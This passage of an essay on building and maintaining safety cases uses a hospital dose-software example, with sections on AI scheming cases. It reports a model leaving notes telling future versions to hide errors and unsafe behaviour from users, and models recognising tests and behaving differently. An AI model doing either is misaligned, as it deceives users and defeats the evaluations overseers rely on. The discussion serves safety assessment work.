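As worded, the claims are reasonable intermediate claims. The public can understand them, and each is a separate area of work. Apollo still needs leaf claims below them that its team can check.

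The agreement should supply some of the missing details. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Apollo's access as limited to agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods. The published claims should state the same limits. Otherwise, readers could take "Training did not incentivize subversion" to cover every model OpenAI has trained.

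All four claims also need a definition of "subversion", which is hard to define. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. One reviewer might call this subversion because the instructions were meant to make later versions less honest, while another might disagree because they were about hiding things from users, not from the model's developers. Apollo and OpenAI could settle such cases by agreeing on a list of borderline examples before anyone reads the records.

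For the claim about training, somebody has to decide whether an incentive can exist if the model never acts on it. Suppose a grading program would have given full marks for subversion, but the model never tried it. Under the rule in the table, this would not count as an incentive, because the rule compares only rewards that the model received. Apollo could check that rule directly, because OpenAI is going to provide results from training runs, including rewards and the available reasoning. A claim about what the program would have rewarded needs different evidence, such as an examination of the program.

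OpenAI's claim about evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, is that this testing doesn't elicit subversion. The claim in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is that the testing suggests the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version is close to a measured claim, while Apollo's is closer to a useful claim. A safety case would need both, along with a side-claim that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests. This side-claim needs good evidence because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness its staff had seen so far.

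The claim about internal use is much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear attempt would refute it, but a search that finds nothing covers only the records examined. A suitable leaf claim would be "Reviewers examined every recorded session of model M from January to March and found no attempt at subversion." By Rushby's test, this finding is weak evidence if the reviewers wouldn't recognise an attempt, so the claim about internal use partly depends on the claim about detection.

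OpenAI uses the word "detectable", while Apollo Research earlier wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". Reasoning that an expert could find after a week with the records is detectable, but the company's monitor may never flag it. Apollo's wording is more useful for safety and would give evaluators something definite to measure, such as whether a named monitor flags at least 95 of 100 transcripts that reviewers have labelled as subversive.

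Even labelling the transcripts could be difficult. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning became so elaborate late in training that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. The labels should therefore include "unclear", with a rule for how to count those transcripts.

Apollo's past conclusions were more modest than these four claims. In July 2026, it reported finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The finding is specific about the model and the comparison, although "substantially" is not quantified. By contrast, "Models have not attempted subversion" allows no exceptions, so whether it is true depends much more on how its terms are defined.

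Outsiders may not see all the evidence. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Publishing the definitions and thresholds before the results would also help, because readers could then see what would have counted as a refutation even if they can't inspect the records.

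### When to stop splitting

If an author stops breaking down a claim too early, people may discover what it should have meant only after collecting the evidence. Suppose the hospital's author leaves "The software handles patients with kidney disease well" as a leaf and attaches the results for the 3,000 records. A reviewer notices that none of those patients was on dialysis. The author may have meant to include dialysis patients, but the testers didn't know that. The hospital now has to run another test or exclude dialysis patients from the approval.

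Splitting a claim too far also causes problems. If the hospital wrote a separate claim for each of 400 medicines on each of 11 wards, it would have 4,400 claims. Each would need enough patient records to test it, but many would have few or none. Harm from combinations of medicines could go unnoticed. Reviewers would spend most of their time on claims that could hardly change the decision.

A practical test is to split a claim only if its parts need different evidence or if different results for them would lead somebody to act differently. Kidney patients should have their own claim because, if the software does badly with them, the hospital can have doctors work out their doses and still use the software for everyone else. Two surgical wards with similar patients, staff and equipment can share one claim. If one later starts admitting many dialysis patients, the author has a reason to split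 the claim.

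## Testing leaf claims and carrying the results back up

Once a leaf claim has a threshold, the author has to decide how many trials the test needs. The hospital's case has two such claims: at most 1 in 1,000 of the software's proposals would harm the patient if given, and the pharmacist misses at most 1 in 100 of these. After testing both, the author has to work out how well the results support the limit of 1 harmful wrong dose per 100,000 proposals.

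### How many trials a test needs

Suppose each proposal has the same probability *p* of being harmful, whatever happened with the others. The software then gets through *n* proposals without a harmful one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The author wants software that is only just at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less. Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − rate)

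rounded up to a whole number. The formula from the braking example is a close approximation to this one when the rate is low.

| What the hospital tests | Limit | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | Not needed |
| The software's proposals | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| The pharmacist's check, with planted errors | 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 |

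A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would pass the test of 2,995 proposals only about 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. The author can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure. For the pharmacists, that test would need 473 planted errors instead of 299. As in the braking example, the author has to choose the pass rule before the test.

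Suppose the software makes a harmful proposal halfway through testing, and the supplier fixes the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems (2025)* cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again from zero. Starting again would discard the failure, which is evidence about the software.

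### Combining the two results

"95% confidence" can mean two things. In the test formula, it means that software worse than the limit passes at most 5% of the time. On this reading, the hospital can combine the two tests without adjusting them. If the system's rate exceeds 1 in 100,000, at least one of the two rates is above its limit, and the system would fail that test at least 95% of the time.

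The medical director, however, wants to know how sure she can be that the claims are true. That also depends on what she believed before the test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving (2025)* describes a common starting assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption, 2,995 harmless proposals would make her almost exactly 95% sure that the software's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

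If the author is also 95% sure about the pharmacists, she has 5% doubt about each claim. In the worst case the doubts add up, and she can be only 90% sure that both claims are true. To keep the total doubt within 5%, she can allow 2.5% for each claim, which requires 3,688 proposals and 368 planted errors. This is cautious, because the criterion limits only the product of the two rates, and very careful pharmacists could make up for slightly worse software. But she doesn't have to assume anything about how the two doubts are related.

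Passing both tests doesn't protect the hospital if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. If pharmacists miss 1 in 10 of the software's real errors, the system could still give 1 harmful wrong dose per 10,000 proposals, ten times the committee's limit. Planting more errors of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often pharmacists miss planted errors.

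Planting errors that the software has really made would remedy this, but if the software passed its own test, it made no harmful proposals to plant. The author could instead use errors from earlier releases or run the software on deliberately difficult records. Neither source is sure to match what will happen on the wards, but both are better than invented errors.

### What each extra leaf costs

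The total doubt grows with the number of leaf claims. Ten leaf claims, each held with 95% confidence, guarantee only 50% confidence that all ten are true. If the doubts are independent, the figure is about 60%, which is still far too low for a decision about patients. To guarantee 95% confidence in all ten together, the author needs 99.5% confidence in each.

The hospital's case already has a third leaf, because the author split the software's claim into one for patients with kidney disease and one for everyone else. Sharing the 5% of doubt equally among three leaves raises the number of records needed to test the kidney disease claim to 4,093, so the 3,000 records in test set 2 would no longer be enough.

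Splitting by hazard can require many more test proposals, because the author may have to divide the permitted rate as well as the doubt. Suppose the author lists ten ways a proposal can be harmful and divides the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 equally among them. Each hazard then has a limit of 1 in 10,000, and at 99.5% confidence its test needs 52,981 proposals. With separate samples, the ten tests would need 529,810 proposals in total, compared with 2,995 for the undivided claim.

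The hospital doesn't need separate samples, though. Pharmacists can check each proposal for all ten hazards, so one sample of 52,981 can serve all ten leaves. If they find none of the hazards in the first 2,995 proposals, that result already supports the undivided claim at 95% confidence. Testing the total rate therefore usually requires fewer proposals than testing each hazard against its own limit.

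### Trials that aren't independent or representative

The formula applies to independent trials. If the 2,995 proposals come from 300 patients with about ten proposals each, one patient's record may cause errors in all ten of that patient's proposals, while the other patients' proposals have none. In the worst case, the hospital has only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1 in 100.

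*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* examines an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. In one of its examples, more and more tests without a failure eventually *reduce* the assessor's confidence that the limit holds, because a very long run of successes would also occur if every test merely repeated the result of the one before. The effect disappears if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, because that would explain the long run too.

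The trials also have to resemble real use. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American bombers in the Second World War. Bullet holes were counted only on planes that returned from missions, and these had more holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines hadn't come back, so the armour should go on the engines rather than the fuselage.

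A test set of past patients can have the same fault. If the hospital selects only records with complete blood results, it leaves out patients who were moved to intensive care before their results arrived, and they may be the ones whose doses are hardest to get right.

### Models that recognise a test

With AI models, even realistic test cases may not be representative. A model may detect that it is being tested, as Apollo Research found with Muse Spark, and behave differently.

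If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its test results could be much weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. It misbehaves 1 time in 100 in the tests it doesn't recognise and in real use, where it never thinks it is being tested. Evaluators would then see misbehaviour in only 1 test in 1,000. If they ran 2,995 tests without seeing any, only about 300 of those tests would be informative. If the model recognised every test, none would be informative, however many they ran.

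The bias could also go the other way, as it did when OpenAI compared how models treated warnings in tests and in real use. Evaluators can't correct for the difference unless they know its size. They can try reading a model's reasoning to estimate how often it recognises a test, but it might do so without writing that down.

A dose model that only receives a patient record and returns a number seems less likely to cause this problem, although imaginary patients may still differ from real ones in ways that affect its output. The hospital can avoid the difference by running the software on live ward data while doctors keep working out the doses themselves. The software receives exactly what it would receive in use, but no patient gets a dose it proposed. The pharmacists are harder to test this way because they know when a trial is on.

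### How strongly a result favours the claim

A reviewer may be very confident in a claim after seeing the evidence only because they were already confident before. Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes, which compares confidence in a claim C before and after the evidence E:

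Keynes = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Another comes from I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing during their wartime codebreaking. Like Rushby's measure for choosing evidence, it compares P(E | C) with P(E | ¬C), but it uses their ratio:

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Keynes's and Good's measures can give different impressions of the same evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert who goes from neutral (50%) to confident (90%), which gives a Keynes measure of 0.26 using base-10 logarithms. They call this "rather lukewarm". But the Keynes measure can't exceed 0.30 for someone who starts at 50%, even if the evidence makes them certain. Good's measure for the same change is 0.95 and has no upper limit, which makes it more useful for comparing strong pieces of evidence.

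To use Good's measure, the author must also say what "false" means. Suppose the claim is that the software makes harmful proposals at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and it makes none in 500 trials. This result is about 92 times as likely at the claimed rate as at 1 in 100, so it is strong evidence against a rate ten times higher than claimed. However, it is only 1.65 times as likely at the claimed rate as at 1 in 500, so it tells a reviewer who worries that the software is twice as dangerous as claimed almost nothing. To reach 92 to 1 against a rate of 1 in 500, the hospital would need about 4,500 trials without a harmful proposal.

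After many successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little support for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected given both the first piece and the truth of the claim. They therefore suggest following tests with a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

### Failures too rare to test for

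The hospital might just be able to test its limit directly. Its software could process 299,572 past records quickly, but pharmacists would need about 5,000 hours to mark its proposals at one minute each. The test would also leave out the pharmacist's check.

In aviation, a direct test is out of the question. A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no other information can conclude from a test without failures. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

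*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000 and a 95% chance of about 53 more. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first need to see a billion such hours, which is about 115,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time until the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test with one copy takes about 16 months. But they point out that somebody also has to check whether each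 answer is right, which is often slower than running the system.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones show up first and the rest become increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing somebody will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject other writers' reading of these papers as setting a fixed limit, often put at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, but then the main doubt is whether the simulator and the test oracle are right, and running more tests doesn't remove that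 doubt.

### Starting with some confidence already

Engineers do certify aircraft, and those aircraft have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers already have reasons, such as careful design and formal verification, to believe that the software has few or no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines such a belief with test results.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. With CBI, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)* explains that the method then uses the set of probabilities that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

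With that 80% belief, the hospital would need 1,731 harmless proposals instead of 2,995 to reach 95% confidence in its limit of 1 in 1,000. But if it could defend 80% confidence only in that limit itself, its confidence under CBI would stay at 80% however many tests it ran. In the most pessimistic case, the software is either exactly at the limit or very slightly above it, and no number of harmless proposals can distinguish the two. CBI therefore helps only if the assessor has reason to believe the system is clearly safer than the limit requires.

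Most of the confidence in the aviation argument also comes from the initial belief. Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees *n* hours without a failure, can expect another 10 × *n* hours without one. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the chance of this is about 96%, but the assessor's initial belief already implied a 95% chance that the system would never have a critical failure. The test adds more confidence about the near future, since the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is at least 98.7%. It is therefore reasonable to start with a few aircraft for a few months and extend the period with experience, which researchers call "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software (2026)* describes a version for self-driving vehicles.

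The 95% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose development method has worked every time so far. With no prior knowledge of how often the method works, the probability that the next project succeeds after *n* successes in *n* projects is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row, and few companies have such a record, because "success" here means software that proved extremely reliable in use.

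Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure and design that could justify belief in their properties. Nobody at the hospital expects the learned dose model to be free of faults, so the hospital can't use the aviation argument. It could still use CBI with a belief that the failure rate is low, perhaps based on results from other hospitals that use the same release, if their patients and records are similar enough.

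### The dispute over one confidence figure for a whole case

Some researchers want to go further and calculate a single figure for confidence in the top-level claim. They assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers at every step up the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such proposals and found examples where nine gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

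One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. The evidence that engineers eliminated one of them is bad, with a support score of only 0.05. The technique still gives the claim that the system is safe a score of 0.765, which counts as acceptable, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the bad. Graydon and Holloway then merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anybody knows about it. The score falls to 0.079 and the case becomes unacceptable, so the verdict in this example depends on how finely the author split the list of hazards.

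In another example, confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in safety falls only from 90% to 86%. This would be a serious fault in the hospital's case because it relies heavily on side-claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that such techniques fail because they use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves. They check soundness first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. Their own early method multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims of a step, or added up the doubts, but this also had strange effects. If a claim has 95% support from testing, adding a separate analysis that gives 90% support lowers the product to about 86%, although the extra evidence should increase confidence.

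In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend those calculations for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a step has several subclaims. Subclaims that address the same concern in different ways can raise confidence in the parent claim, while subclaims that each cover a different part of the problem may not. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the new method, but they still treat it as secondary to checking the logic and looking for defeaters.

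Bloomfield and Rushby mention bad decisions involving both words and numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals. Graydon and Holloway mainly ask for evidence that different assessors get similar figures and that systems whose cases have higher figures have fewer accidents. Avoiding the known counterexamples doesn't provide that evidence, so a single figure seems a poor basis for approving a system. It may still help an author compare two versions of the same case or decide what to test next.

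A backup claim could be more useful to the medical director. Strigini (2025) notes that regulators like arguments of the form "even if my main claim is wrong, I can still claim this weaker limit", and he thinks they are right to. If the hospital has good evidence that pharmacists catch at least 9 in 10 of even the hardest errors, its backup claim could be that the system gives at most 1 harmful wrong dose per 10,000 proposals. The director would then know roughly how often harmful doses could occur if the planted errors turned out to be too easy, and could decide whether to limit the first months to a few wards.

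## Updating the case when the system or the evidence changes

When the supplier replaces model 7 with model 8, the hospital has to find out which parts of its safety case still hold. If it repeated every test and review, it might not finish before the next update arrived.

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima note that two safety standards, ISO 26262 for cars and UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, call for developers to analyse the impact of a change and then update the case. However, they found no standard in any industry that gives concrete techniques for doing this.

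### Tracing a change through the case

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, offer a procedure for cases drawn in GSN:

1. Notice a change that could make the case wrong.
2. Find the evidence, context or requirement that it challenges.
3. Follow the links in the diagram to every claim it might affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Repair it from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

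The first step can be difficult because the change may not involve the design. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. If it goes off too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and a safety case that relies on them to react is no longer sound. The hospital's pharmacists could likewise stop reading proposals carefully after months of good ones.

In the third step, a challenge to evidence spreads up to the claims that rely on it. A change of context spreads further, to the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim. The hospital attaches its configuration record to the top-level claim, so replacing record 3 with record 4 puts the whole case in question. An engineer then has to decide which parts the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a mistake could hide serious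 consequences.

The diagram doesn't show every dependency. For example, a fault tree may use failure rates from a separate analysis of the components, and GSN has no arrow to link the two pieces of evidence. At the hospital, pharmacists use the same dosing guide to mark the software's proposals and to choose the planted errors. If doctors find a mistake in the guide, the author has to remember that both tests relied on it.

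### Where the tracing can stop

In one of Kelly and McDermid's examples, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and a separate set of tests both support the claim that it does. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second claim loses its support, but the tests still support the 5-second claim with time to spare, so the engineers don't need to trace the flaw's effects any further.

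If an analysis tool turns out to be faulty, a safety case author could leave the argument weaker, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning it is probably best. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the author changes the figure in the lower claim and leaves the 5-second claim unchanged.

Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone. The hospital's case has no margin, because 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 100 is exactly the committee's limit. If the hospital required the software to make at most 1 harmful proposal in 2,000, the pharmacists' miss rate could double before the system exceeded the limit. The stricter requirement would also double the number of harmless proposals needed in testing.

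A change to the system or the evidence sometimes undermines the top-level claim. Kelly and McDermid suggest looking for new evidence, restricting the context or weakening the requirement. New evidence can restore the claim as the medical director approved it. The other two repairs change the claim's scope or its acceptance criterion, so she has to decide again whether to approve it. She also needs to know if no repair works, because she would then have to withdraw her approval.

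### How much work tracing saves

Kelly and McDermid say that tool support is vital for non-trivial examples, but they don't measure how much time their method saves. Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 describing 26 methods for maintaining safety cases. They compared what the methods can do, such as whether they find indirect effects, but not how many hours or how much money they save. It is therefore hard to say how much an organisation would gain by adopting one of these methods.

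A review comparing 26 methods found that 17 can wrongly flag parts of a case that a change hasn't affected. Only eight automatically follow a change beyond the parts it affects directly, and only two estimate the impact in numbers. At the time of the review, engineers in industry still did this work by hand.

False alarms waste time and could be dangerous, because an engineer who has dismissed 100 harmless flags may dismiss the next one without checking, much as the train drivers cancel the buzzer. But a tool that flags too little may be worse, because the impact of a change might not be obvious, as Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) warn in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*.

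### Containing a change with modules and contracts

Another way to limit the work is to divide the case into modules. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, suggests stating for each module which claims it supports, what evidence and context it contains, and what it requires from other modules. A contract records what two modules must provide each other. If a team changes its module but still meets the contract, the rest of the argument can stay the same.

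For example, the supplier could maintain a module about the software, and the hospital could maintain one about the pharmacists. The contract might require that at most 1 in 1,000 proposals would harm the patient if given. When model 8 arrives, the supplier would show that it meets this limit, and the hospital would leave its module unchanged.

This contract isn't enough, though. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of model 8's proposals is harmful, half the rate of model 7, but 40% of the harmful ones involve patients with failing kidneys and the rest are tenfold overdoses. If pharmacists miss 1 in 10 of the kidney errors and 1 in 200 of the tenfold overdoses, they miss about 4% of all harmful proposals, and about 2 harmful doses per 100,000 proposals would reach patients. With model 7, just under 1 would reach patients if 95% of its errors were tenfold overdoses. The system would therefore be more dangerous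 with model 8, even though the model makes fewer harmful proposals and the supplier has kept to the contract.

The contract therefore also needs a limit on the errors that pharmacists find hard to spot. Kelly warns about such interactions between modules, and about safety objectives that "fall down the cracks" because each team assumes the other is handling them. The supplier might assume the hospital makes sure blood results are up to date, while the hospital assumes the software checks their dates.

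Companies that build products on frontier models rarely get a module from the developer. RobotCorp tried to use Google DeepMind's scheming case as one, but that case covered Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish the assumptions their claims depend on and the model's known failure modes. They also want evaluation results tied to an identified configuration, so that customers can tell when the results are out of date.

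### One case for many versions of a product

A supplier may also sell many versions of the same software. Ten optional features allow up to 1,024 versions, too many to write a separate case for each. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) describes a single case for the whole product line. If the supplier changes a feature, the paper's analysis shows how the change affects each version's case.

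This shortcut is correct only if it gives the same result as analysing every version separately. Murphy and colleagues write the general condition as

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)

Here x is the product line and c is one choice of features. The right side selects the version with those features and applies the ordinary analysis f to it. The left side applies f↑, an analysis adapted to product lines, to the whole line and then selects the result for that version.

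In earlier work, the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify its framework for building such cases. The 2025 article gives the full formal account of the framework, extends it to changes in the product line, and applies it to a line of medical devices.

A proof of this condition shows that nothing is lost by analysing all the versions together, but it doesn't show that the evidence is good. In one of Murphy and colleagues' examples, a program checks that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm. Experts still have to judge whether the formula the program checked expresses that requirement.

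The approach also seems to help less when a supplier replaces a learned model, because a new model can change any dose in every version that uses it, while an optional feature may affect only a few parts of the case.

### Metrics that show a claim may be false

The hospital also has to notice when a claim stops being true without anyone announcing a change. It can tie the claim to a safety performance indicator, which is a metric with a threshold. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and the author starts tracing from that claim.

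Suppose the software makes 10,000 proposals a month, and pharmacists record every harmful one they reject. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, they would record about 10 a month. The hospital could set the threshold at 16, because a true rate exactly at the limit would produce 16 or more in fewer than 5% of months.

An indicator tied only to the committee's limit of 1 in 100,000 would be much slower. At that rate, the hospital would expect one harmful wrong dose every ten months, so it might take years to notice that the rate had doubled. Indicators are more useful for claims lower in the case, where the relevant events are common enough to count.

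But if pharmacists stop reading carefully, they reject fewer harmful proposals and the software appears to improve. The hospital needs another indicator for the claim about pharmacists, such as the share of proposals they approve in under five seconds.

AI developers have begun to consider similar rules for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds that would block further work. In a safety case, this metric would bear on the side-claim that a model behaves in real use as it does in tests. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and don't apply to deployment.

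### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case connects its claims to current data about the system, so that software can flag any claim that is in doubt. In the hospital's case, a program could compare the model number in each test report with the one in the configuration record. On the day record 4 replaced record 3, the program would flag every report about model 7.

Checkable Safety Cases, one of the methods that Cârlan and colleagues reviewed, automatically checks whether a case is consistent with other descriptions of the system. In 2024, Cârlan and other researchers proposed a system for managing frontier AI safety cases that uses automatically checkable arguments. Lee and colleagues have since built on that proposal. In their design, one tool updates the case after each round of design or testing, another helps regulators or independent reviewers check it, and a registry stores the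 approved versions.

According to Lee and colleagues, current practice rarely captures how AI developers keep discovering new capabilities and ways of failing as they test a model. An automatic check can detect that a report is about the wrong model, but even with better tools it probably can't detect whether past patients' records still resemble those of patients now on the wards.

If a case updates itself, the director may also lose track of what she approved. A sensible rule would be to let software suspend a claim but require a person to restore it. The hospital would then lose some time to a false alarm, but a software mistake couldn't bring an unsafe system back into use.

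### Expiry dates, revalidation and new stages of use

The top-level claim in RobotCorp's case covers the coding agent, and any updates to it, for three months. Barrett and colleagues define the agent's configuration as its model version, scaffold (the software around the model) and permissions. If any of these changes, RobotCorp has to revalidate the agent. Until the agent passes, it may propose code but not merge it into the company's products.

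The claim therefore covers versions that don't exist yet, and tests of the current version can't support it for those versions. It depends on another claim, that no new version can merge code before passing revalidation. RobotCorp hasn't yet gathered the configuration records and test results it would need to show that this rule works.

The expiry date helps with changes that don't trigger the rule. One of the case's open defeaters is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. For instance, they might review its code less carefully even if the configuration stayed the same. The case expires after three months, so somebody then has to review all of it again. However, expiry doesn't remove faulty code from robots that customers are already using.

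A developer can also reopen the case when a model moves to a new setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated test environments. For internal use, it tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse. A model that is acceptably safe in isolation can be dangerous with millions of users, so each stage should have its own top-level claim, which somebody approves before the model moves on.

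A model can also change a lot within a stage, especially during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this documentation may fall well short of a full safety case.

A third option is to review a model when it becomes more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The proposal would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture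 improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the other evaluations missed these improvements too, a model could become much more capable without triggering a review.

### When the same sentence means something else

A stable top-level claim is useful only if people notice when its meaning changes. Suppose model 8 gives a confidence score with each proposed dose, and the hospital lets pharmacists skip the proposals with high scores. The author edits the context to say that pharmacists check "proposals with low confidence". The wording of the director's top-level claim stays the same, but pharmacists no longer check the doses for many patients.

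RobotCorp's claim could change in the same way. If the company raised its threshold for unacceptable harm from a $10 million loss to a $1 billion loss, the top-level claim would have the same wording but be much easier to support.

The hospital can separate the context entries into two kinds. Some identify the version of the system, such as the model number. Others determine what the director is accepting: the patients, the wards, the pharmacist's role and the limit on harm. Her approval letter names configuration record 3, so somebody has to approve record 4. She could leave that to the safety committee if only the version has changed, but she should decide herself about any change to what she is accepting.

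Small changes can also add up. The hospital might exempt one group of low-risk medicines from the pharmacist's check in May, another in July and a third in October, and each exemption might look minor. The committee should therefore compare every new version of the context with both the previous version and the one the director last approved.

### Replacing the model in the dose case

Suppose the supplier replaces model 7 with model 8 and changes nothing else. The scope and the acceptance criterion stay the same, so the author doesn't have to reword the top-level claim. But the hospital shouldn't use model 8 on patients until the claim has support again.

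| Part of the case | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A system within the committee's limit is acceptably safe | Nothing, because this doesn't depend on the model |
| At most 1 in 1,000 proposals for patients with kidney disease are harmful | Retests on 4,093 records |
| At most 1 in 1,000 proposals for other patients are harmful | Retests on 4,093 records |
| The two groups include every adult patient | Nothing, because this is true by definition |
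| Past records resemble the data on the wards | Checks whether model 8 uses any information that model 7 didn't |
| The software never proposes more than the maximum dose | Keeps the inspection of the code, and runs a few tests to confirm that the cap applies to model 8 |
| Pharmacists miss at most 1 in 100 planted errors | Keeps the result if proposals look the same on the screen |
| The miss rate holds for the software's real errors | Reviews the claim, and tests pharmacists again if model 8 makes different errors |
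| Pharmacists can only accept or reject a proposal | Nothing, if the supplier hasn't changed this function |

The claims about pharmacists may need updating, though they would be easy to overlook because the supplier has changed only the software. If model 8 adds a convincing explanation to each dose, pharmacists may trust it more and miss more errors. The hospital would then have to repeat the test with planted errors.

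The two tests of the software involve 8,186 records. If two pharmacists each spend a minute on every record, they need about 273 hours between them. With a new model every month, they would need nearly 3,300 hours a year, roughly the working time of two full-time pharmacists. The top-level claim can stay the same through these updates, but the hospital has to repeat the work of supporting it each time. The hospital may do better to accept only two updates a year, plus any that fix a dangerous fault.

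Frequent updates also give bad models more chances to pass. At 95% confidence, a model just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test. If the supplier submitted twelve such models in a year and the hospital tested each on new records, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 46%. Reusing records would save work, but the supplier could learn which patients earlier models got wrong and adjust the next model to do well on them. The hospital should withhold its test records from the supplier and be suspicious of a pass that follows several failures.

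## Reviewing a case for claims that are too vague or too finely split

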